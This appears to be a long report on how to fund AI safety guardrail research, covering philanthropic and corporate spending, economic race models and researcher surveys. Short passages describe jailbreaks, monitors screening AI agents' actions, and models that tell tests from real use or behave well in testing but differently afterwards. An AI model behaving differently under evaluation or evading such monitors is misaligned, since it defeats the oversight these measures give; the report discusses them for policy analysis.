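# How to Attract Research Money and Researchers to AI Safety Guardrails Before Systems Become Dangerous

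## What is guardrail research, and who pays for it now?

Guardrails are technical methods that keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system from causing serious harm. Some work during training, some are tests run before release, and others work while people use the system. Guardrail research involves inventing these methods, testing whether they work, and repairing them when attackers get around them. It competes for money, skilled people and computing power ("compute") with research that makes AI systems more powerful, and it gets far less of the money and compute.

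Philanthropists, governments and some AI companies have tried to narrow the gap, mostly with grants. Researchers have proposed other tools, including prizes, purchase commitments, tax credits, spending rules, liability and insurance. Timing matters because research takes years and a guardrail is of little use if it arrives after the dangerous system.

### What counts as a guardrail

The term is broad, and four examples give its range.

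A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests. In adversarial training, testers write attacks such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse), and the developer trains the model on them until it responds properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, rates the method as effective, though some attacks still succeed. A developer needs an example of a failure before it can train against it, so attackers stay ahead. One crowdsourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

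A filter is a second program, outside the model, that checks each request or each answer and blocks what looks harmful. Bengio and colleagues consider filters very effective against accidents and misuse, though running them takes extra compute and some attacks get past them.

Monitoring matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that a monitor screened every action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is over 20,000 blocked actions in a month. A second monitor reads the records afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts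 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

The fourth kind of guardrail research is testing models before release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Such tests have since become harder to trust because models can more often distinguish a test from real use.

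None of these is enough alone. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual approach, which combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and a monitor for the whole system. Each layer is a separate research problem. The definition excludes laws and company policies, even when they are the reason a company installs a guardrail.

### Safety research, capability research and the overlap

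Safety research aims mainly to create or test guardrails, while capability research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. These definitions are based on aims because the same work can produce both kinds of result. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Bengio and colleagues call this the principal way of making models helpful and harmless. The same training run therefore creates a guardrail by making the model less harmful and improves the product by making it more helpful.

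Anyone counting the money has to decide how to classify work that serves both safety and capability. In accounts of its compute, Anthropic classified work that served the two equally as capability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend the same bias as part of a limit on the compute that companies spend on capability. They would rather label some harmless work as capability than let capability work pass as safety, because companies under a limit would reword their projects to escape it. Although counting everything an AI company does as capability would be simplest, they prefer a narrower rule, partly so that companies can still spend the rest of their compute on safety.

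Grant applicants face the same temptation, since they gain by describing capability work as safety. Westover and Sheffield concede that the boundary between the two is too fuzzy for any classification to track which work speeds up capability. Every total below therefore depends on where someone drew that boundary.

### Three families of incentive

Push funding is money that arrives before the work does, as a grant does. If the research fails, the funder has lost the money.

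Pull funding is money that a sponsor promises for a result and pays only if the result is achieved. One form is the inducement prize, which a sponsor announces in advance for meeting a stated goal. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) proposes such prizes, worth at least $1 million each, and distinguishes them from awards for past achievement. Another form is the advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to subsidise purchases of it, if it meets a set standard. With pull funding, the researchers or their backers lose money if a project fails.

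The third family consists of rules that change what a company must pay. Liability law can make a company pay for the harm its system does. An insurer can cover that risk for a premium and charge less to a company with better guardrails. A spending rule requires a company to spend a fixed share of its budget on safety research, and a tax credit lowers the tax bill of a company that does such research.

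Proposals often mix the families. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests a measure from each of the last two: a rewards programme of millions or even billions of dollars for safety breakthroughs, and an agreement among frontier companies (those that train the most capable models) to commit a percentage of profits or research hours to safety. The rewards would make safety research lucrative, and the agreement would make it harder for a company to gain by cutting corners, provided its rivals signed too.

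Bengio and colleagues sort the instruments differently. They separate "positive" incentives, which reward a company for protective work, from "negative" ones, which determine who bears the cost of harm, and they treat direct funding and prizes apart from both. Their list concerns societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes, rather than guardrails. But they say incentives are needed because the benefits are spread so widely that each party is inclined to underinvest, and that reason applies to guardrails too. The two schemes fit together as follows.

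| Instrument | Family | Place in Bengio and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Push | Direct funding |
| Prizes | Pull | Competitions and prizes |
| Advance market commitments, public procurement | Pull | Positive incentives |
| Tax credits, lighter regulation | Rules | Positive incentives |
| Liability, insurance | Rules | Negative incentives |
| Spending rules | Rules | Not listed |

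Tax credits are hard to classify. They work through what a company owes, which groups them with rules, but they resemble grants in that a company can collect one whether or not its research succeeds. The division into push and pull is still more useful to a funder, because it shows who bears the risk of failure and what the funder must know beforehand. A grantmaker must be able to judge people and plans, while a prize sponsor must be able to define success in advance.

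### What the funders give

Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy and funded mainly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field, for example through training programmes) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

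These are commitments to pay, often over several years. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems, will receive more than $70 million over two years. So a good part of the billion dollars committed in 2026 will reach researchers in 2027 or later.

The best single source on the other funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a small grantmaking platform. The sums below are as of November 1, 2026, and many are Manifund's best guesses from public information.

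| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Status of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Expected: an estimate, with no list of grantees yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Expected: a target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Expected: an upper limit that also covers causes outside AI |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Expected: a plan, with over $60M raised by August |
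| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Committed: recommendations from a finished round, still open to revision |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected: a first round with no published results |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Expected: an estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Expected: an estimate, with no awards announced from the 2026 calls |

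Four smaller funders add about $33 million for 2026. They are the only funders for which the bulletin lists much money that has clearly been paid out already. Manifund had moved $7.05 million through its own platform by November 1, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, had given about $9 million.

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, using Manifund's figure for Coefficient. The 2026 total is less reliable because most of it is money that funders intend to give. The 2025 total is also uncertain. Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million, while Coefficient reports $351 million, because Manifund added up the public lists of two funds that cover a somewhat wider subject. Those lists also omit some grants and change over time. One fund's 2025 total dropped from $97 million to $85 million within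 weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged far more than it has paid out. Bengio and colleagues record its pledge of $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience. By late September 2026, according to figures collected by Manifund, the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, most of which have nothing to do with guardrails, and had disbursed nearly $200 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but five months later it had not published who would get them.

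Some money appears in two rows. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants on Manifund's platform. The overlaps that Manifund names add up to less than $20 million for 2026, even if all of BlueDot's grant money came from Coefficient, so they barely change the total. Longview's row could include a larger overlap, since Longview mostly advises other donors on where to give, and nobody has published a reconciliation.

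The overlap among donors matters more in practice. Moskovitz, who is behind Coefficient, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied $34 million. Both men also help fund Lightcone Commons. Even if no dollar is counted twice, an applicant who sees eight or ten separate funders depends, for much of the money, on the decisions and fortunes of a few people.

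Manifund's table leaves out public money and several corporate gifts. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the funders above. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised compute that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of agents. Two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly offer university teams about $1.5 million per team. A full count would be higher than $1.85 billion, but it is hard to say by how much because some gifts are in kind and some pooled funds draw on the same donors.

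Nearly all of this is push funding. The clearest exceptions in Manifund's bulletin are a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for frontier companies' inspections of one another, and $75,000 in prizes for finished work from a small fund for research on AI systems that accept correction. Together they make up at most about 1 percent of the total expected for 2026.

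### What the companies spend

Anthropic's accounts give the most detailed comparison, because the company does little besides AI and has just filed to go public. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on them, up from $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025, according to prospectus figures reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

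At that rate, Anthropic spends about $49 million a day on compute. The $1.85 billion that philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026 would cover a little over five weeks of that. Philanthropy is also not catching up. If funders give as much as they expect to, their total will have slightly more than tripled in a year, while Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

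The comparison overstates the gap in one respect, because compute spending includes the cost of running Claude for paying customers as well as the cost of research. It also understates the gap, because it covers only one company. OpenAI's Stargate project, a plan for data centres, involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times count cited by The Indian Express, although some of them are conditional. These figures are commitments to future spending, so they are comparable to the pledges behind the larger numbers in the philanthropic table, not to the payments.

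Anthropic gave no figure for its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus but, as The Indian Express noted, acknowledged that such research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives the first of what the company says will be regular figures on how it divides its compute. In the week of July 13 to 20, about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was about 12 percent.

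The share of effort that goes to safety is probably higher than 6 percent. Soni reported that the company counts work evenly balanced between safety and capability as capability work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) adds Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, so a safety team could have far more than 6 percent of the researchers while using 6 percent of the compute. On the other hand, the figure covers a single week that the company chose.

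If all $8.95 billion of compute in the first half of 2026 had gone to research, and if the July week were typical, 6 percent would be about $540 million in six months, before salaries. That is a ceiling, and the true figure must be a good deal smaller because much of the compute served customers. Even at a third of the ceiling, one company's safety compute would amount to about $180 million in half a year, roughly the pace at which Coefficient was committing money in 2025. The frontier companies are therefore quite possibly the largest payers for guardrail research when taken together, and the philanthropic table may cover the smaller part of the field, but the public evidence cannot settle this.

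Anthropic also has plenty of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts its cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion in June 2026. A $10 million grant would make little difference to a company with that much money, but it can start an institute outside the AI companies. In 2026, Coefficient approved a grant of that size to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found a centre where leading mathematicians will work on AI safety.

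There is no public total for what frontier companies spend on safety research, in dollars or in staff. There is also no common definition of safety research, so readers can't compare Anthropic's 6 percent with a rival's figure. A company could improve its figure by reclassifying other projects as safety research without outsiders noticing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own figures. Such audits would still miss salaries and would require agreement on which work counts as safety.

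## Why do companies have reason to invest too little in guardrails?

A company invests too little in guardrails if spending one more dollar on them would prevent more than a dollar of harm, but the company has a commercial reason not to spend it. Even careful managers who understand the danger can spend too little, because the company's accounts include only the harm that the company itself bears.

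The argument that AI companies invest too little in guardrails has three parts. A company bears only some of the harm its systems may do, its rivals can copy what its safety researchers find, and it can lose the market by spending time on safety. No frontier company publishes its safety spending in dollars, so the argument rests mostly on incentives and models of them, with some support from what companies tell their investors.

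### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a guardrail costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 100. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 counts as 100. Suppose also that the company would bear only 5 of the 100 itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. The other 95 is an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it. The company would spend 10 to save 5, so it is better off not building the guardrail, even though society as a whole would gain 90.

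These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the company's share of the harm. At 5 percent, the company doesn't build the guardrail. Above 10 percent, it builds it without outside pressure. Even at 5 percent, it would build the guardrail if it cost 4 instead of 10. By this reasoning, companies will neglect expensive guardrails whose failure would mostly hurt strangers, but not all guardrails. In this example, a subsidy of slightly more than 5 would change the decision, as would a legal rule that made the company bear slightly more than 5 of the other 95.

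A company can bear only a small share of the largest harms, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected valuation at more than $1 trillion. If a catastrophe cost the world $20 trillion and wiped out a company worth $1 trillion, the company's shareholders would bear only a twentieth of the loss.

Some of the harm also falls on rivals. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that prevents such an incident also protects its competitors' business, but they don't pay it for doing so. It remains exposed to their mistakes too, and Anthropic warned that other companies may not adopt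 similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### Findings that rivals can copy

Suppose the guardrail in the example is a new training method, which the company publishes and two rivals of similar size adopt at almost no cost. The harm prevented rises from 100 to 300. The extra 200 is a spillover, the benefit of research that others can use without paying for it. The company still saves 5 and pays 10, so it has no more reason to develop the guardrail than before.

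Copying can also remove an incentive the company did have to build the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail would attract safety-conscious customers worth 12 in profit for as long as no rival had it. The company would then gain 17 in total for a cost of 10, so it would build. Once rivals copy the method, those customers have no reason to prefer this company, so it loses the 12 and the project is again a net loss of 5. A company that foresees this can either keep the method secret, which preserves its profit but leaves rivals' systems unprotected, or not develop it.

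Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats copying as a benefit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt published safety methods and feel pressure to match responsible practices. He says much of the pressure comes from job candidates who tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he does not measure how often or how fast rivals adopt anything. But the arithmetic above leaves out the motive he describes. A company that wants the whole industry to be safer counts part of the 300 as its own gain, so publication is a reason for it to do the research.

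Competitors can copy capability findings too, so copying alone cannot explain why companies would favour capability research. Companies also earn more from a capability finding before it is copied. A better model brings in revenue from the day of release, while its developer can keep much of the method secret. A guardrail against harm to strangers earns little even while it is secret. Copying weakens incentives most when the company's own share of the benefit was already small.

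### What a delay costs

Safety work uses chips, staff and time that a company could use to build its next product. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic says new models drive customer use, and therefore revenue, so staying at the frontier requires continuous releases.

The conflict is sharpest over compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has historically exceeded supply. A chip running safety experiments could therefore have served a paying customer or trained a stronger model instead. By Gan's reading of one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A company like that could take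 extra safety compute mostly from its other research, with little loss to customers.

The cost of delay can decide whether a company builds the guardrail. Suppose testing it delays a release by a month and the company loses 20 in profit to a rival that releases on time, raising the guardrail's full cost to 30. Even a company that bore a quarter of the harm, 25 out of 100, would not build it. If every rival had to wait the same month, however, the company would keep much of the 20, because customers would have no better product to switch to. Agreement among competitors can therefore reduce the cost of delay, but it does not directly address harm to outsiders.

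Amodei (2026) relies on this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his proposal to slow the industry down. He blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and argues that companies pacing their work together would gain time for safety research without giving up commercial advantage. Anthropic has agreed on its own to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will not slow down on its own, and it says it would lose to rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its research. Wang and Soni note that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the September essay appeared. The timing fits the argument about competition, but it is not evidence that the release was unsafe.

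### The original race model

The formal version of this argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

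A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. A team with e = 0 is just as happy for a rival to build the safe AI, while a team with e = 1 considers that as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n when there are n equal teams, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

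s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If enmity between the two teams drops by half, they choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero. In this model, more competitors and more hostility make the race more dangerous, while a higher μ makes it safer because cutting corners gives a team less of an advantage.

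The racing teams hurt themselves as well. If two fully hostile teams both took complete safety precautions, each would expect a payoff of 0.5, since each would win half the time. At the level of safety they choose, each expects 0.25. Both would prefer an agreement to be safe, but each would gain by breaking that agreement.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. In their model, two hostile teams with μ equal to 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows any team's capability. If each team knows only its own, the chance of disaster rises to 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 42 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Publishing how far each company has got could therefore intensify a race, even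 though publishing safety methods would help.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, pointed out that teams in the 2013 model do not adapt their strategies over time, and that the model includes no rewards or penalties for safe behaviour. They proposed a race with many rounds, in which teams earn money from intermediate products and react to one another. Real AI companies also earn money along the way, so they have customers to lose. The 2013 model also treats every precaution purely as a handicap, but some guardrails, such as training on human ratings, improve the product.

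### Gan's model of a race with shared risk

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same problem quantitatively in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers several labs during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

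The danger comes from keeping a powerful model in use, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one, which adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks. Slower development gives this knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to risk at each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs. If none occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

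Consider a lab deciding whether to take one more month. With three labs and Gan's baseline numbers, a month's delay costs it 0.25 percent of its expected payoff, because the payoff comes later, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize fall. That makes 2.75 percent. By slowing down alone, it removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by slowing down together. So it will accept the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut total hazard by about three times 2.75, or 8.3 percentage points. (Hazard here is the risk added up over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.)

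If a common rule makes all three labs wait, no lab's odds of winning change, so the only loss is the 0.25 percent from waiting. As a group, the labs would accept a month's delay for one thirty-third of the safety benefit that a racing lab requires.

Gan reports the following outcomes for three labs. The finishing times for the two higher safety shares follow from the model's formula for arrival dates.

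| Situation | Compute for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, 5% of compute for safety | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, 10% for safety | 58.9% | about 17 months | 67.5% |
| Racing, 25% for safety | 75% | about 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule, 5% for safety | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay, 5% for safety | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

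A fivefold increase in every lab's safety share lowers the risk by only 21 percentage points because the labs respond by going faster. Better safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, so each lab can pursue the prize more aggressively. When Gan instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk fell from 75 to 66 percent. It would have fallen to 63 percent if the labs had not sped up. The model probably exaggerates this response when labs devote 25 percent of their compute to safety. In that case they put the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model, whereas an actual company needs the revenue.

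The common rule is extreme in the other direction, since a research share of 0.06 percent for almost six years is close to a halt. The version that limits the delay to a year is much closer to anything companies or governments have discussed, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Both versions maximise the labs' joint payoff and leave out everyone else's losses, so even the stricter one corrects only the conflict among the labs.

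Many of the numbers in the model are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent, the three companies and the judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the 5 percent for safety, the size of the prize and the 50 percent that racing labs spend on capability research. Gan then set the reward for a head start so that labs would choose that 50 percent. The model therefore cannot show that companies race, and calculates only the 69 months, the 6 percent and the 53.6 percent that follow from a race of that speed.

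Those results change with the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and a racing lab requires about 7 times as much safety from a month's delay as the group would, instead of 33 times. Below about 12 percent, no size of reward for a head start reproduces the assumed race, because the labs' impatience and neglect of shared risk already make them race harder than assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the chance should be higher if takeoff is fast. The results also depend on safety research being productive. If the labs learned nothing from it, delay would only prolong the danger, and a common rule would not slow them down.

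Gan's model explains why racing companies leave too little time for guardrail research to work, and why part of any extra safety budget is lost to extra speed. A more basic limit is that it does not explain why a company would choose a small safety budget. Gan fixed the share of compute that goes to safety. A lab free to choose that share would move compute to safety from serving customers, which brings the lab no benefit in the model.

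Restraint by one company achieves little in this setting. If one lab adopts the coordinated pace alone, its two rivals reduce their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of the reduction when all three labs are bound by the same rule. The risk would be 53 percent with two racing labs and 81 percent with four, which agrees with the 2013 result that more competitors make the race worse.

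Gan's result on open publication implies that free copying of capability work would remove the reason to race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Copying is usually a worry because it weakens the incentive to do research, but here that effect would be useful. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released.

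### Safety that customers pay for

The opposing argument is that companies bear a much larger share of the harm from many AI failures than in the example, where the company bore 5 of 100 and refused to spend 10. Many failures hurt the AI company's own customers. A business whose chatbot insults its customers or gives them false legal advice will complain, ask for a discount or change supplier. If that costs the AI company more than 10, it builds the guardrail in its own interest.

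Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it expects the market to reward reliable and trustworthy systems, according to Wang and Soni. It also warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, NDTV Profit reports. CBS News notes that people harmed by its models could also sue it. Yet the company describes the returns on safety investment there as unclear, even though it has strong reason to present its spending to investors as profitable.

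Companies also build guardrails that few customers ask for, such as the safeguards against biological weapons that several added in 2025. Concern for their reputation, fear of regulation and the convictions of their staff may all have contributed, and any of these can raise spending above what sales alone would justify.

Nikita Tsoy of INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, gives the fullest analysis of the commercial motive in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). Tsoy models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build services on it, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. The language model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancellation. Each accident costs the firm money through penalties or a damaged reputation. Safety training makes accidents rarer, but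 each addition to the training data helps less than the last.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, and after that decides how much further training to add with its own data. Finally, the firms compete for customers. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm.

Tsoy found that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. This gives each firm a reason to spend on safety, even though the sales it takes from rivals don't benefit the industry as a whole. Competition therefore increases safety spending here, unlike in the race models, where it erodes safety.

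Firms can invest more in safety than is best for industry profit and still invest too little for everyone else. Tsoy compares the firms' spending with a second benchmark, market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from the product to the industry's profit. Suppose three firms offer moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, the firms then have about 29 percent more safety data than is best for industry profit and about 9 percent less than is best for market welfare. With five firms and closer substitutes (0.8), they have about 9 percent more than is best for market welfare. Neither benchmark counts the direct harm accidents do to consumers, so both understate how much investment in safety is worthwhile.

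The provider is in a weaker position because its training benefits every firm that uses the model, but it collects only the share of that benefit it can negotiate in fees. Suppose it captures half, charges a subscription, and has training data that carry over moderately well to the firms' tasks (again 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). As long as the firms still add their own training, the provider invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately, and none has a reason to pay for a benefit its competitors also receive.

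In very competitive markets, the provider can also invest more in guardrails than the industry would want, so this result doesn't always hold. But when the provider underinvests, the shortfall is at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, the only ones able to change how the underlying model is trained.

Tsoy restricts the analysis to small, frequent errors and excludes catastrophes. This matters for the wider argument because a travel agency can count its chatbot's mistakes, put a price on them and compare suppliers, but it cannot observe the chance that the underlying model will help someone make a weapon. If that happened, the agency would bear almost none of the loss. Tsoy also assumes that the provider suffers no direct damage to its reputation and has no legal liability, although an extension that makes the provider liable gives similar results.

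Tsoy and the race models are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. Customers notice small errors and can punish a supplier for them, so suppliers compete for customers partly by reducing them. The race models concern harm that customers neither see nor bear.

### What guardrail vendors sell

A firm that deploys a language model can also buy protection from a specialist, typically a filter between the firm's application and the model. The filter checks for prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document or web page that hijack the model), leaks of confidential data, and abusive or off-topic answers. Other vendors attack a chatbot before its launch and report what they got it to do.

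Large security companies have bought several of these start-ups. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. This suggests that customers pay for AI guardrails for much the same reasons they pay for firewalls, to protect their own data, systems and reputation. Some of the research behind these guardrails also applies to worse dangers. A method that stops a hidden instruction from hijacking a booking agent may also stop one from hijacking an agent with access to a power company's network.

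Outside vendors can sell much less protection against the dangers that concern safety researchers most, such as a model that behaves well in testing but differently afterwards, or one that picks up a harmful aim during training. Studying these dangers often requires access to the model's internal workings or training process, which frontier companies rarely give vendors. A firm that rents the model also has little reason to pay for such research, because the research would also protect everyone else who uses the model and many people who don't.

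Frontier companies have a commercial motive to fund some guardrails against serious danger because they would bear much of the loss themselves. Anthropic's monitoring of its own research agents, for example, protects its code and experiments from agents that go wrong, and protecting a model from theft also protects the company's most valuable property. The motive is weakest for a guardrail against rare, very large harm to outsiders, especially if it delays a release and rivals can copy it for free.

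## Why do researchers choose capability work?

People with AI skills can choose among many of the jobs that companies offer. Most AI researchers say safety research deserves more priority, yet most of them work on something else. Pay, computing power, access to models, the difficulty of measuring success, academic careers and insecure funding may help explain why. Funders can remove some of these obstacles much more easily than others.

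### What researchers say and what they publish

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest survey, from December 2024, 72 percent of 1,580 respondents favoured more or much more AI safety research, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The share was 49 percent in 2016 and 69 percent in 2022, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*.

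The true share may be lower. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 percent replied. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

Respondents may also have had different dangers in mind. In the same survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 46 percent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent of whom named existential risk as their main concern. Some researchers may also want society to do more safety research but expect other people to do it.

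Researchers can support safety research without wanting to slow AI development. Of the respondents, 34 percent preferred faster development over the next five years and 34 percent preferred slower. In a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

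Some researchers who say AI safety deserves more priority know little about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to core safety concepts. Funders can fix this fairly cheaply by paying for courses and introductory workshops.

Estimates of the share of published research that concerns safety depend on which research is counted. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers the main machine learning conferences, while *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI, which produces text or images. The widest count is in *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University.

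| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | All papers accepted at the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences from 2019 (2026 excludes NeurIPS) | A language model's judgment from the title and abstract; includes interpretability, the study of how models work inside | 0.3% in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 8.3% in 2026 |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI papers by universities and companies, January 2020 to March 2025 | "Safety and reliability", in eight categories that include alignment, testing and governance | 14% of academic papers, 20% of company papers |
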